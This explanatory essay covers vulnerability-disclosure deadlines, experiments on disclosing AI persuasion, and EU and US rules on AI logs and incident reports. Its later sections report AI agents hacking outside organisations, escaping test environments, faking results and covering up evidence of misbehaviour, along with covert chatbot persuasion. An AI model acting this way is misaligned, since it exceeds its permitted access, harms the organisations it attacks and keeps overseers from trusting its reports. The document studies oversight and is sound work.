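On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced its "90 + 30" policy with a fixed rule. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the maker has repaired them, with a few exceptions such as flaws already under attack. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich argues that the extra 30 days for installing repairs had become pointless because attackers could learn what they needed from the repair.

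Three days later Anthropic announced that it would cut its own 90-day deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. It says that models can now help write repairs and that other people increasingly discover the same flaws. If somebody else has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw each day, the chance that it stays private for 90 days is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 74% for 30 days. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, the figures are 91% and 97%, so a shorter deadline helps little.

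Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still intends to wait, generally for 30 days after a repair appears, before publishing full technical details. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* explains that users need time to install the repair. The policy also allows extensions for maintainers who are making progress. It does not cover findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic has not said which deadline applies to those.

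Two hypothetical flaws illustrate the effects of the different rules. One is in a browser whose maker controls the updates, and the other is in a chip driver that phone makers must build into their own software.

| Event | Browser | Chip driver |
|---|---|---|
| Finder reports the flaw | day 0 | day 0 |
| Repair appears in public code | day 10 | day 80 |
| First users can install it | day 14 | day 150 |
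| 90% of users have installed it | day 30 | day 240 |
| Publication under the old 90 + 30 rule | day 44 | day 110 |
| Publication after a fixed 90 days | day 90 | day 90 |
| Publication after a fixed 30 days | day 30 | day 30 |

A 90-day wait is too long for the browser. The details stay secret for 60 days after nearly everyone is safe, even though skilled attackers have been able to study the repair since day 10. Under the old rule, the details would have come out on day 44, so Project Zero's new policy at first means a longer wait for quickly repaired flaws, unless the maker asks for earlier publication.

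A 90-day deadline is too short for the chip driver, because it makes the flaw public 60 days before any phone owner can install the repair. But the repair is visible from day 80, so a later deadline would protect phones mainly from attackers who cannot work out the flaw from the repair, and AI models are making that group smaller. Phone owners would gain more if phone makers delivered the repair sooner. A 30-day deadline suits the browser, but it would make the driver's flaw public 50 days before a repair existed.

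Repair times suggest that many makers are not ready for a 30-day deadline. By 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 flaws from 2026 that makers had repaired, with a median time of 42 days. They had repaired 54 within 90 days, 36 within 60 and only 19 within 30. Makers may speed up when the deadline shortens, but the list of repairs leaves out 44 flaws that were still within their deadlines and six that had passed them. Five of those six were in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

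### The arguments for publication and for delay

The main argument for publishing flaws on a fixed date is that it pressures software makers to fix them sooner. Project Zero reports that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Neither example has a comparison group, so the companies might have improved anyway, but the long delays before the deadlines existed make some effect likely.

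Publication also lets outsiders check the repair. Project Zero has seen first attempts at repairs that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Publication helps users choose which repairs to install first, too, which matters when one company issues more than a thousand in a month.

Software makers told Project Zero that strict deadlines can backfire. A company might repair a flaw that has a deadline before a more dangerous one that doesn't, or might give up on a deadline it considers impossible. They also worried that attackers would use the published details of unrepaired flaws. Project Zero used to reply that these details barely helped attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took considerable skill, and people with that skill had other flaws to use.

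AI weakens that answer. If attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as they see its repair, a detailed report of an unrepaired flaw is probably just as useful to them. AI therefore weakens the case for secrecy after a repair but strengthens it before one. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has short-term benefits, and is therefore shortening the deadline in stages. The case for shortening it to 30 days depends largely on how often attackers find the same flaws independently, and neither organisation gave a rate when it announced its new policy.

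Telling only a trusted group about flaws favours its members, though it seems like a compromise. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 large companies and operators of critical infrastructure early access to its strongest model for finding flaws, under confidentiality agreements. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic allowed them to share findings more widely in May 2026, after critics including the congressman Josh Gottheimer objected to limits on warning others. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower repairs.

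### Installation as the disclosure date

Once a user has installed a working repair, knowledge of the software flaw is no longer useful against that user, so installation gives a natural date for publishing the details. A trading agent's log, by contrast, may remain sensitive for as long as the agent keeps the same decision rule.

Chrome comes close to using that date by restricting details until a majority of users have updated, although a bare majority can leave almost half of them exposed. A higher threshold may never be reached. If 15% of devices are too old to receive updates, a 90% threshold will prevent publication indefinitely, and the owners of those devices will never learn that they should replace them. A rule based on installation therefore also needs a final deadline for publication.

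Outsiders often cannot tell when users are safe. Project Zero listed 57 repaired flaws but knew in only 11 cases when the first user's device received protection. Companies that deliver their own updates can count installations and could publish the percentage every week without revealing anything about the flaw.

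## Telling people that an AI is trying to influence them

When an AI agent tries to change what people believe or do, the people who learn about the attempt may be its targets. This differs from disclosing a software patch, which attackers study in order to harm somebody else. Targets who know about the attempt may resist it, but in some experiments disclosure made little difference, and in others people were easier to persuade when they thought they were facing a machine.

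An operator can disclose that an AI is acting, what it is trying to achieve, or how it works. A campaign's chatbot, for example, could tell users that it is an AI, that it wants them to support a housing reform, or that it chooses its arguments to suit their earlier answers.

### Playing a cooperation game with a bot

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of this game. 350 played another person, and 348 played a bot that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. The researchers correctly told roughly half of each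 group whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

Overall, participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. But people who knew they were playing a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less than people who thought it was human, which eliminated the bot's advantage over human partners. The two groups behaved much the same in the first round. The gap opened in the second and third rounds, even between people whose partners had made identical choices so far. The bot may have widened the gap later, because it learned to predict less cooperation from people who knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to seek mutual cooperation.

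Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested a remedy by telling another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that players did better if they treated it like a human. These people cooperated no more than those who were told only that it was a bot.

The games took place in 2017 and 2018, before most people had used a capable chatbot. Dvorak and three co-authors ran a larger experiment with ChatGPT and 3,552 people, published in 2025 as *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. People were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player, but not when they knew only that it might be. A general notice that some players are AI systems may therefore reduce cooperation much less than a label on each AI player would.

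### Labels on AI-written arguments

A player's decision to cooperate depends on what they expect their partner to do next, whereas readers can judge a written argument by its content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human expert or to nobody. Support rose by 9.7 points on average on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about a fifth. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

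The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and a label might matter more on issues where readers already distrust the other side. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which arguments were much less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, and another in which the label hardly mattered because the messages suited each reader's personality.

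*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to a chatbot rather than a person. They discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Many people in Tomaino's pilot studies thought that an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) reports a similar result from Lu and Tormala, who found people more receptive to opposing views when they thought the message came from an AI.

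Both the lost cooperation and the extra persuasion could come from people's belief that a machine will not respond as a person would. Players who believe this have less reason to build goodwill with a bot, and people in a discussion have less reason to defend their opinions.

### Disclosing the aim

People react more strongly to a warning about an AI's motives. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots argued about politics with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%) but did not significantly reduce their general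 trust in AI.

In the second experiment, some participants were also told which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning that also named the direction reduced it by 3.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Knowing the chatbot's exact aim therefore seems to have mattered less than being reminded that it might be selective with the facts.

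*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found less resistance when the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories. The chatbot normally reduced people's confidence in a theory they held by 10.9 points out of 100, compared with 9.1 points when the researchers announced beforehand that it would try to change people's minds. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so disclosure may have weakened the effect by more than the 1.8 points observed, but the researchers estimated a probability of 97% or more that at least half of the effect remained. Forbidding the AI to use facts and reasoning weakened the effect much more, cutting the reduction to 3.8 points. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a related experiment in which the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to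 an "expert".

The political warning also gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot's arguments, while the conspiracy notice disclosed only that the chatbot was trying to influence them. The topics also differed. Both sides of a political dispute usually have reasonable arguments, so it makes sense for readers to give evidence less weight if they suspect it is selective. The case against a conspiracy theory is often strong enough to remain convincing even when readers do this.

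Commercial persuasion also seems to work when it is disclosed, though for less reassuring reasons. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) marked a random fifth of a catalogue of e-books as sponsored and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to receive. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

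| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

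The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's success by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Hiding the attempt reduced it by 20.5 points, presumably because the model could not use some of its more effective but more obvious methods. A company might therefore sell more by persuading customers openly than by hiding the attempt. If it does hide the attempt, customers will seldom notice, so an overseer who waits for complaints will miss most cases. The overseer needs to see the model's instructions as well as its conversations.

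### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden influence over a much longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

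Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This does not mean that disclosure made the AI 21 times as persuasive. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise and then avoid attracting attention. The open conversation also came last, so its arguments were probably fresher in people's minds. Intensity and timing can both matter a great deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, and that only about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

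To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give two groups the same persuasive chatbot for the same length of time and tell only one group that it is trying to persuade them. Experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by Costello and colleagues come close to this for single conversations. In those experiments, disclosure either reduced persuasion or made no detectable difference, so the advantage of the open conversation in the eight-week study probably came from something else.

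Velez and colleagues conclude instead that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it. If only 5% of users agreed to an open conversation, and it moved them 21 points, the average shift among all users would be about 1 point, the same as from covert argument. An operator who wants to influence a whole population may therefore prefer secrecy, even though each open conversation works much better.

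### Disclosing the method

An AI can also use information that people do not know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot in virtual reality had four conversations with each of 24 people and argued against their views. Halfway through, just before the third one, they learned from an experimenter that the chatbot would start using measurements of their pulse and pupils. Everyone learned this at the same point, so a change in their behaviour could also be due to practice or tiredness.

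More experiments have tested *nudges*, small changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open. The best-known nudge is the *default*, the option people get if they do nothing. In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change.

Bruns and colleagues tested whether a default still works once people know about it in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). In a laboratory experiment with 442 people, they suggested a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence their decision, others what its purpose was, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of the three notices significantly weakened this effect. Loewenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Warning: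 You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), using forms that recorded people's wishes for end-of-life medical care. In experiments by Paunov, Wänke and Vogel, explaining how a default works made people more likely to follow it, perhaps because the explanation seemed honest.

Defaults may still work after disclosure because changing the setting still takes effort and people may still regard the default as a recommendation. It is harder to draw conclusions about other nudges. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of many kinds of nudge and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, but Maier and colleagues calculated that it fell to 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If a nudge has almost no effect when undisclosed, we learn little from finding that disclosure doesn't change its effect.

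These experiments are also an imperfect guide to AI agents. A default is a fixed setting that people can see and usually change in seconds. An agent can choose a different default for each user and revise it after every visit, so the user would learn much less about what the agent is doing from a notice that "this setting may influence you."

### Consent

Even if disclosure makes an intervention less effective, an operator might still owe it to people, for the same reason that a surgeon asks permission to operate even though some patients will refuse an operation that would have helped them. Some of the lost effect comes from people who did not want to be influenced, so counting all of it as a drawback assumes that they were wrong to refuse.

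In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, disclosing an agent's aim is part of letting people inspect its reasons, because how far they should trust an argument to be complete depends on who is making it and why.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human, because the question reveals what it is. They suggest that people could instead agree on a general policy in advance, and compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury cannot tell whether a musician is a man or a woman. But the jury knows that the screen is there, while someone who takes a bot for a human does not know that anything is hidden unless they remember agreeing to the policy. Dvorak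 and colleagues' result is somewhat encouraging, because people who knew that their partner might be an AI behaved no worse for knowing it.

Interventions that people would be glad of afterwards raise a harder objection. Suppose a chatbot persuades 20 out of 100 smokers to quit when it hides its aim, but only 10 when it announces it. The ten whom the announcement kept from quitting might well say later that they wish they hadn't been told. If respecting people means giving weight to what they want on reflection, hiding the aim seems to respect these ten more than disclosing it.

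However, the operator must predict who will approve, and has a reason to be optimistic. The influence itself can also produce approval, since a person who has come to accept an argument will be glad to have heard it. The book experiment shows how easily people approve. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and 30% to 39% kept it. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the choice again. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most of those who had kept their book did so again, even though the chatbot had steered them toward books that the researchers picked at random, without regard to their interests.

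The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so a notice at the start did not replace a full explanation at the end. An operator who appeals to later approval also has to tell people eventually, because they cannot approve of an intervention they never learn about. The objection therefore supports delayed disclosure, not permanent secrecy, and the operator has to keep a log of its interventions so that it can disclose them later.

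### The undisclosed bots on Reddit

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then give an award to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling the members. Some accounts posed as people with personal experience the AI could not have had, such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

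The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. Many members were furious. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators filed a complaint with the university. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The university's ethics committee had earlier advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results. They had argued that they could not test AI persuasion realistically if people knew about the test, and that the risks of AI manipulation made the test worth doing.

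In joining the forum, members had agreed to let strangers try to change their minds, but not to argue with machines, have their old posts searched for personal details, or hear invented stories of abuse. A label identifying the AI would also have exposed the stories as false, so the experiment cannot show how persuasive the same AI would have been if it had disclosed that it was an AI.

Delaying disclosure protected the experiment while it ran, but by the time members were told, it was too late to refuse. The disclosure also gave them reason to doubt moving personal stories by real people. The researchers had given the moderators a list of the AI's accounts, so members could at least find out which comments it had written. Nobody measured whether the people the AI had persuaded changed their minds back.

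## Who may read AI logs and incident reports under current law

The Zurich researchers decided for themselves when to tell Reddit's users about the AI comments. Companies that run AI agents still make many such decisions, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what companies must record or report. None of these laws requires anyone to publish an agent's actions as they happen. Most of the information goes to regulators, and the public gets much less of it, and gets it later if at all.

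### Proposals for following what agents do

Before any of these laws took effect, Chan and colleagues examined three kinds of measure. An *agent identifier* shows people or programs that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. A bank might receive a unique code with each payment an agent makes, along with confirmation that the agent meets certain security standards. In *real-time monitoring*, people or software check an agent's actions as they happen, and might ask the user to review any payment above a set amount. *Activity logs* record some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later study, and can include its memory and reasoning.

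Chan and colleagues would give most of this work to the companies that run agents for users. Such a company can usually see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a bank sees only the agent's dealings with that bank. But records of an agent's actions reveal a lot about its user, and whoever collects them could sell them or use them for surveillance. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, users might also have to keep using agents that serve them badly.

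Chan and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to collect records only where the stakes are high, as in finance and law. The other is to record which tools an agent used, but not the exact inputs and outputs. That might be enough for an agent that books holidays, but not for one that trades. Neither remedy helps with people who run agents on their own computers and keep no records. For these cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents that lack a digital signature.

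Companies and lawmakers have since adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor the agents they use internally. In its *Updates*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking these monitoring systems. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The EU requires companies to mark text, images and other content their AI systems generate, and the deadline for systems already on the market passed on 2 December 2026. An agent identifier would also cover payments and other actions.

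### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has logging rules for *high-risk* systems. National Law Review's examples of high-risk uses are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The category also includes AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

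According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The EU AI Act lists what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant. A provider might log every order that a trading agent places but leave out the prices it responded to.

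Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions instead keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months may be too short for faults that emerge slowly, like the hiring bias that Chan and colleagues describe. If an auditor questions a March decision during an annual audit in December, the company may already have deleted the log.

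Under Article 21 of the Act, regulators must make a reasoned request to the provider to obtain a system's logs, so they normally need some idea of what they are looking for. They also have full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, according to Mishcon de Reya. To get source code, they must show that they need it to check compliance and that other methods have failed or fallen short.

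Article 78 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials to keep what they learn confidential, in particular trade secrets and source code. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but the Act gives these people no general right to read the log. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) find a similar pattern in the Act's transparency rules for developers of AI models. The public gets a summary of the training data, for example, while sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

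Police forces that use AI to identify suspects from recorded images must report this use to two regulators every year, but they can leave out sensitive operational data and combine several deployments in one report.

### What applies in December 2026

The logging rules were due to take effect in August 2026. A few days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

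A provider that sells the first copy of a system before the new date can keep selling the same design without following the high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Providers update AI agents often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Replacing the underlying model probably should count, since it can change how the agent responds to every input.

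The duty to report serious incidents kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably doesn't bind anyone yet. A separate duty now applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports did not cover this second duty.

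The 2026 regulation also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models. The Office now oversees most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. It can inspect these companies' premises, and it can order them to explain their systems or keep any data it needs. An order to keep data could preserve an agent's log well beyond six months if the Office learns of a problem before the company deletes the log.

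### Reporting an incident to the EU

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The European Commission's *Article 73* shortens this deadline to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment also count as serious incidents.

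The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. Without this rule, a company could replace a faulty agent before investigators had a chance to test it.

The authority that receives the report must act within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. Nobody has to publish the report. If the AI Office later fines a company or accepts a binding promise from it, the Office must publish the decision and the company's name, while taking confidential information into account.

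### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws apply only to developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that developers must notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The notice must include the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The state therefore gets the developer's account of the incident but not the agent's log.

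SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies develop the models the law covers that readers may still be able to guess which one was involved in an incident, just as observers could sometimes identify a borrowing bank from the Federal Reserve's district totals.

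Developers must also publish documents about how they manage risks, but they can redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. An overseer can then ask to see it, as with the text behind Anthropic's cryptographic commitments.

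New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta find that they define an incident essentially as California does. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will include large developers that have reported no incidents.

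| Rule | Content | Timing | Detail | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU logs | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Kept for at least six months, mostly from December 2027 | Individual events | Provider and deployer, and regulators on request |
| EU incident reports, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Within 15, 10 or 2 days | Individual incidents | Regulators |
| California incident reports | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days or 24 hours | Short descriptions | State officials |
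| California summaries | Incidents the state has reviewed | Yearly from 2027 | Anonymised and aggregated | Everyone |
| New York and Illinois incident reports | Essentially the same incidents as California | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Individual incidents | State officials |

### Companies still decide what to report

Several AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Fischer and Presta judge that none of these cases clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident, and that no federal law clearly required a report. California's first annual summary could therefore omit the year's best-known incidents.

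The companies decided for themselves when to disclose incidents, and some were slow. After OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

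OpenAI had wanted to finish its internal investigation before sharing its findings, and later apologised for not sharing the preliminary ones sooner. Waiting has some value because an early account may be wrong, but the EU's approach of accepting an incomplete report first would have removed most of the reason to wait.

A broad duty to report can also leave it unclear which incidents are covered. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the company reported this to the AI Office, which considered the report inadequate and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack, because it caused no death, injury or other harm that the Act clearly covers. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding.

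In July 2026, METR proposed that researchers independent of the companies lead or review investigations of such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then rerun an incident under different circumstances, which they could not do with only a log.

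Some AI companies have voluntarily allowed outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack. In the EU, access could become compulsory in some cases, because the AI Office can appoint independent experts to help it supervise the companies in its remit. METR already gives the Office technical assistance.

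Giving outsiders access creates another place from which information can leak. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computers, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. In October, it warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should therefore protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems. If an agent can alter its own log, giving more people access to the log will not reveal what it did.

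### A public fund's bad trade

Suppose a public pension fund in an EU country uses an AI agent to trade bonds. On 6 March 2028 the agent misreads a price feed and sells €2 billion of bonds for 3% less than they are worth, losing €60 million. The fund's staff and the agent's provider find out that day.

The AI Act may not require anyone to report this. Trading for a fund doesn't clearly belong to any of the high-risk uses listed earlier, and if the agent isn't high-risk, the Act's rules on logs and incident reports for high-risk systems don't apply to it. Even for a high-risk agent, those rules may not apply until August 2030 if the provider first sold it in 2027 for use by public authorities and hasn't changed it significantly since.

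The table below is based on the assumptions most favourable to disclosure: the agent is high-risk, the provider first sold it in January 2028, and a trading loss counts as serious harm to property, though this last point is uncertain.

| Who | What they learn under the AI Act | When |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's staff | What the agent did, from any logs they control | 6 March |
| The provider | That the fund has identified a serious incident | Immediately after the fund identifies it |
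| The national regulator | The fund's notice, then the provider's report | Notice immediately, report by 21 March |
| The European Commission | That an incident has occurred | Immediately after the regulator learns of it |
| Pensioners, other traders and the public | Nothing guaranteed | No date |

If the fund is a regulated financial institution, the regulator will generally be its usual financial supervisor, under myctrl.tools' *Article 74.6*. But if the company that developed the underlying model also sells the agent, that company's report may go to the AI Office instead, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national regulator. The provider might also have to file an equivalent report under another EU law. In that case, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so it would not have to report the lost money under the Act.

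If the fund were in California, SB 53 would probably require no report either. It places duties on the model's developer, and a loss of this size is not a critical safety incident. Even a loss of $2 billion might not qualify, because SB 53 counts financial damage only from certain conduct, such as a cyberattack, a theft or an escape from the user's control. The New York and Illinois laws would probably have the same result. Other laws, such as those on public accounts, might still require the fund to disclose the loss.

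Once the sale was over, a record of it would be of little use to other traders, but they could exploit the fault in how the agent reads prices until somebody repaired it. After the repair, secrecy would do little to protect the fund. Even so, the AI Act has no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's two-year rule and sets no date for telling the pensioners.

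## Whether restricted disclosure can keep oversight meaningful

The pensioners in that example might not mind if the agent's log were kept from them, as long as someone competent had read it and could do something about the lost €60 million. Scholars disagree about when such a review is a good enough substitute for publication.

Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, argues in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* that regulators should see how an automated system works. Talbert would withhold its detailed criteria from the people it judges if they have strong incentives to game the system, they have the skill to work out how their inputs affect its decisions, and what the system measures differs from what its operator wants to achieve. Credit scores meet all three conditions. As borrowers came to understand the scoring, an industry grew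 up that raises scores without making anyone more likely to repay. Talbert would still tell people that an algorithm was involved and what kinds of information it used, and would give them a way to challenge the result.

Cofone and Strandburg expect operators to overstate the danger of gaming, so they would test each claim that this danger exists. They would start with the system's *error profile*, which shows how often it makes each kind of mistake for each group. Publishing these rates does not help anyone game the system.

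Suppose two lenders each assess 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay a loan and 200 would not. Both lenders refuse to publish their criteria because they fear applicants would game them. The first approves 80 of the bad borrowers and rejects 20 of the good ones. Its fear is suspicious by Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning, because gaming would only add bad loans, which it already seems to tolerate. The second lender approves 10 of the bad borrowers and rejects 160 of the good ones. Its fear is more plausible, though the 160 good borrowers it rejects could use the criteria to get loans they deserve.

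Cofone and Strandburg would ask lenders to justify unbalanced figures like these. They would respond to poor explanations by requiring further disclosure in stages, perhaps to an auditor, agency or court before the public. They would also treat it as a warning sign if a lender produced no error rates at all. These rates can be hard to estimate, however, because a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. For a trading agent, comparable figures might be how often it broke its own limits and how much it paid above the market price.

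The two approaches conflict most over very bad systems. A wide gap between the measure and the aim satisfies Talbert's third condition, so a poor measure strengthens the case for hiding it from the public. Cofone and Strandburg conclude the opposite, because gaming can hardly make a very poor measure worse, and publicity would press the operator to replace it. Talbert answers that regulators would see the flaw and should have the power to make the operator correct it. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how often regulators act on what they see. They are closer on systems of middling quality, where Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret measure is sometimes the best one available.

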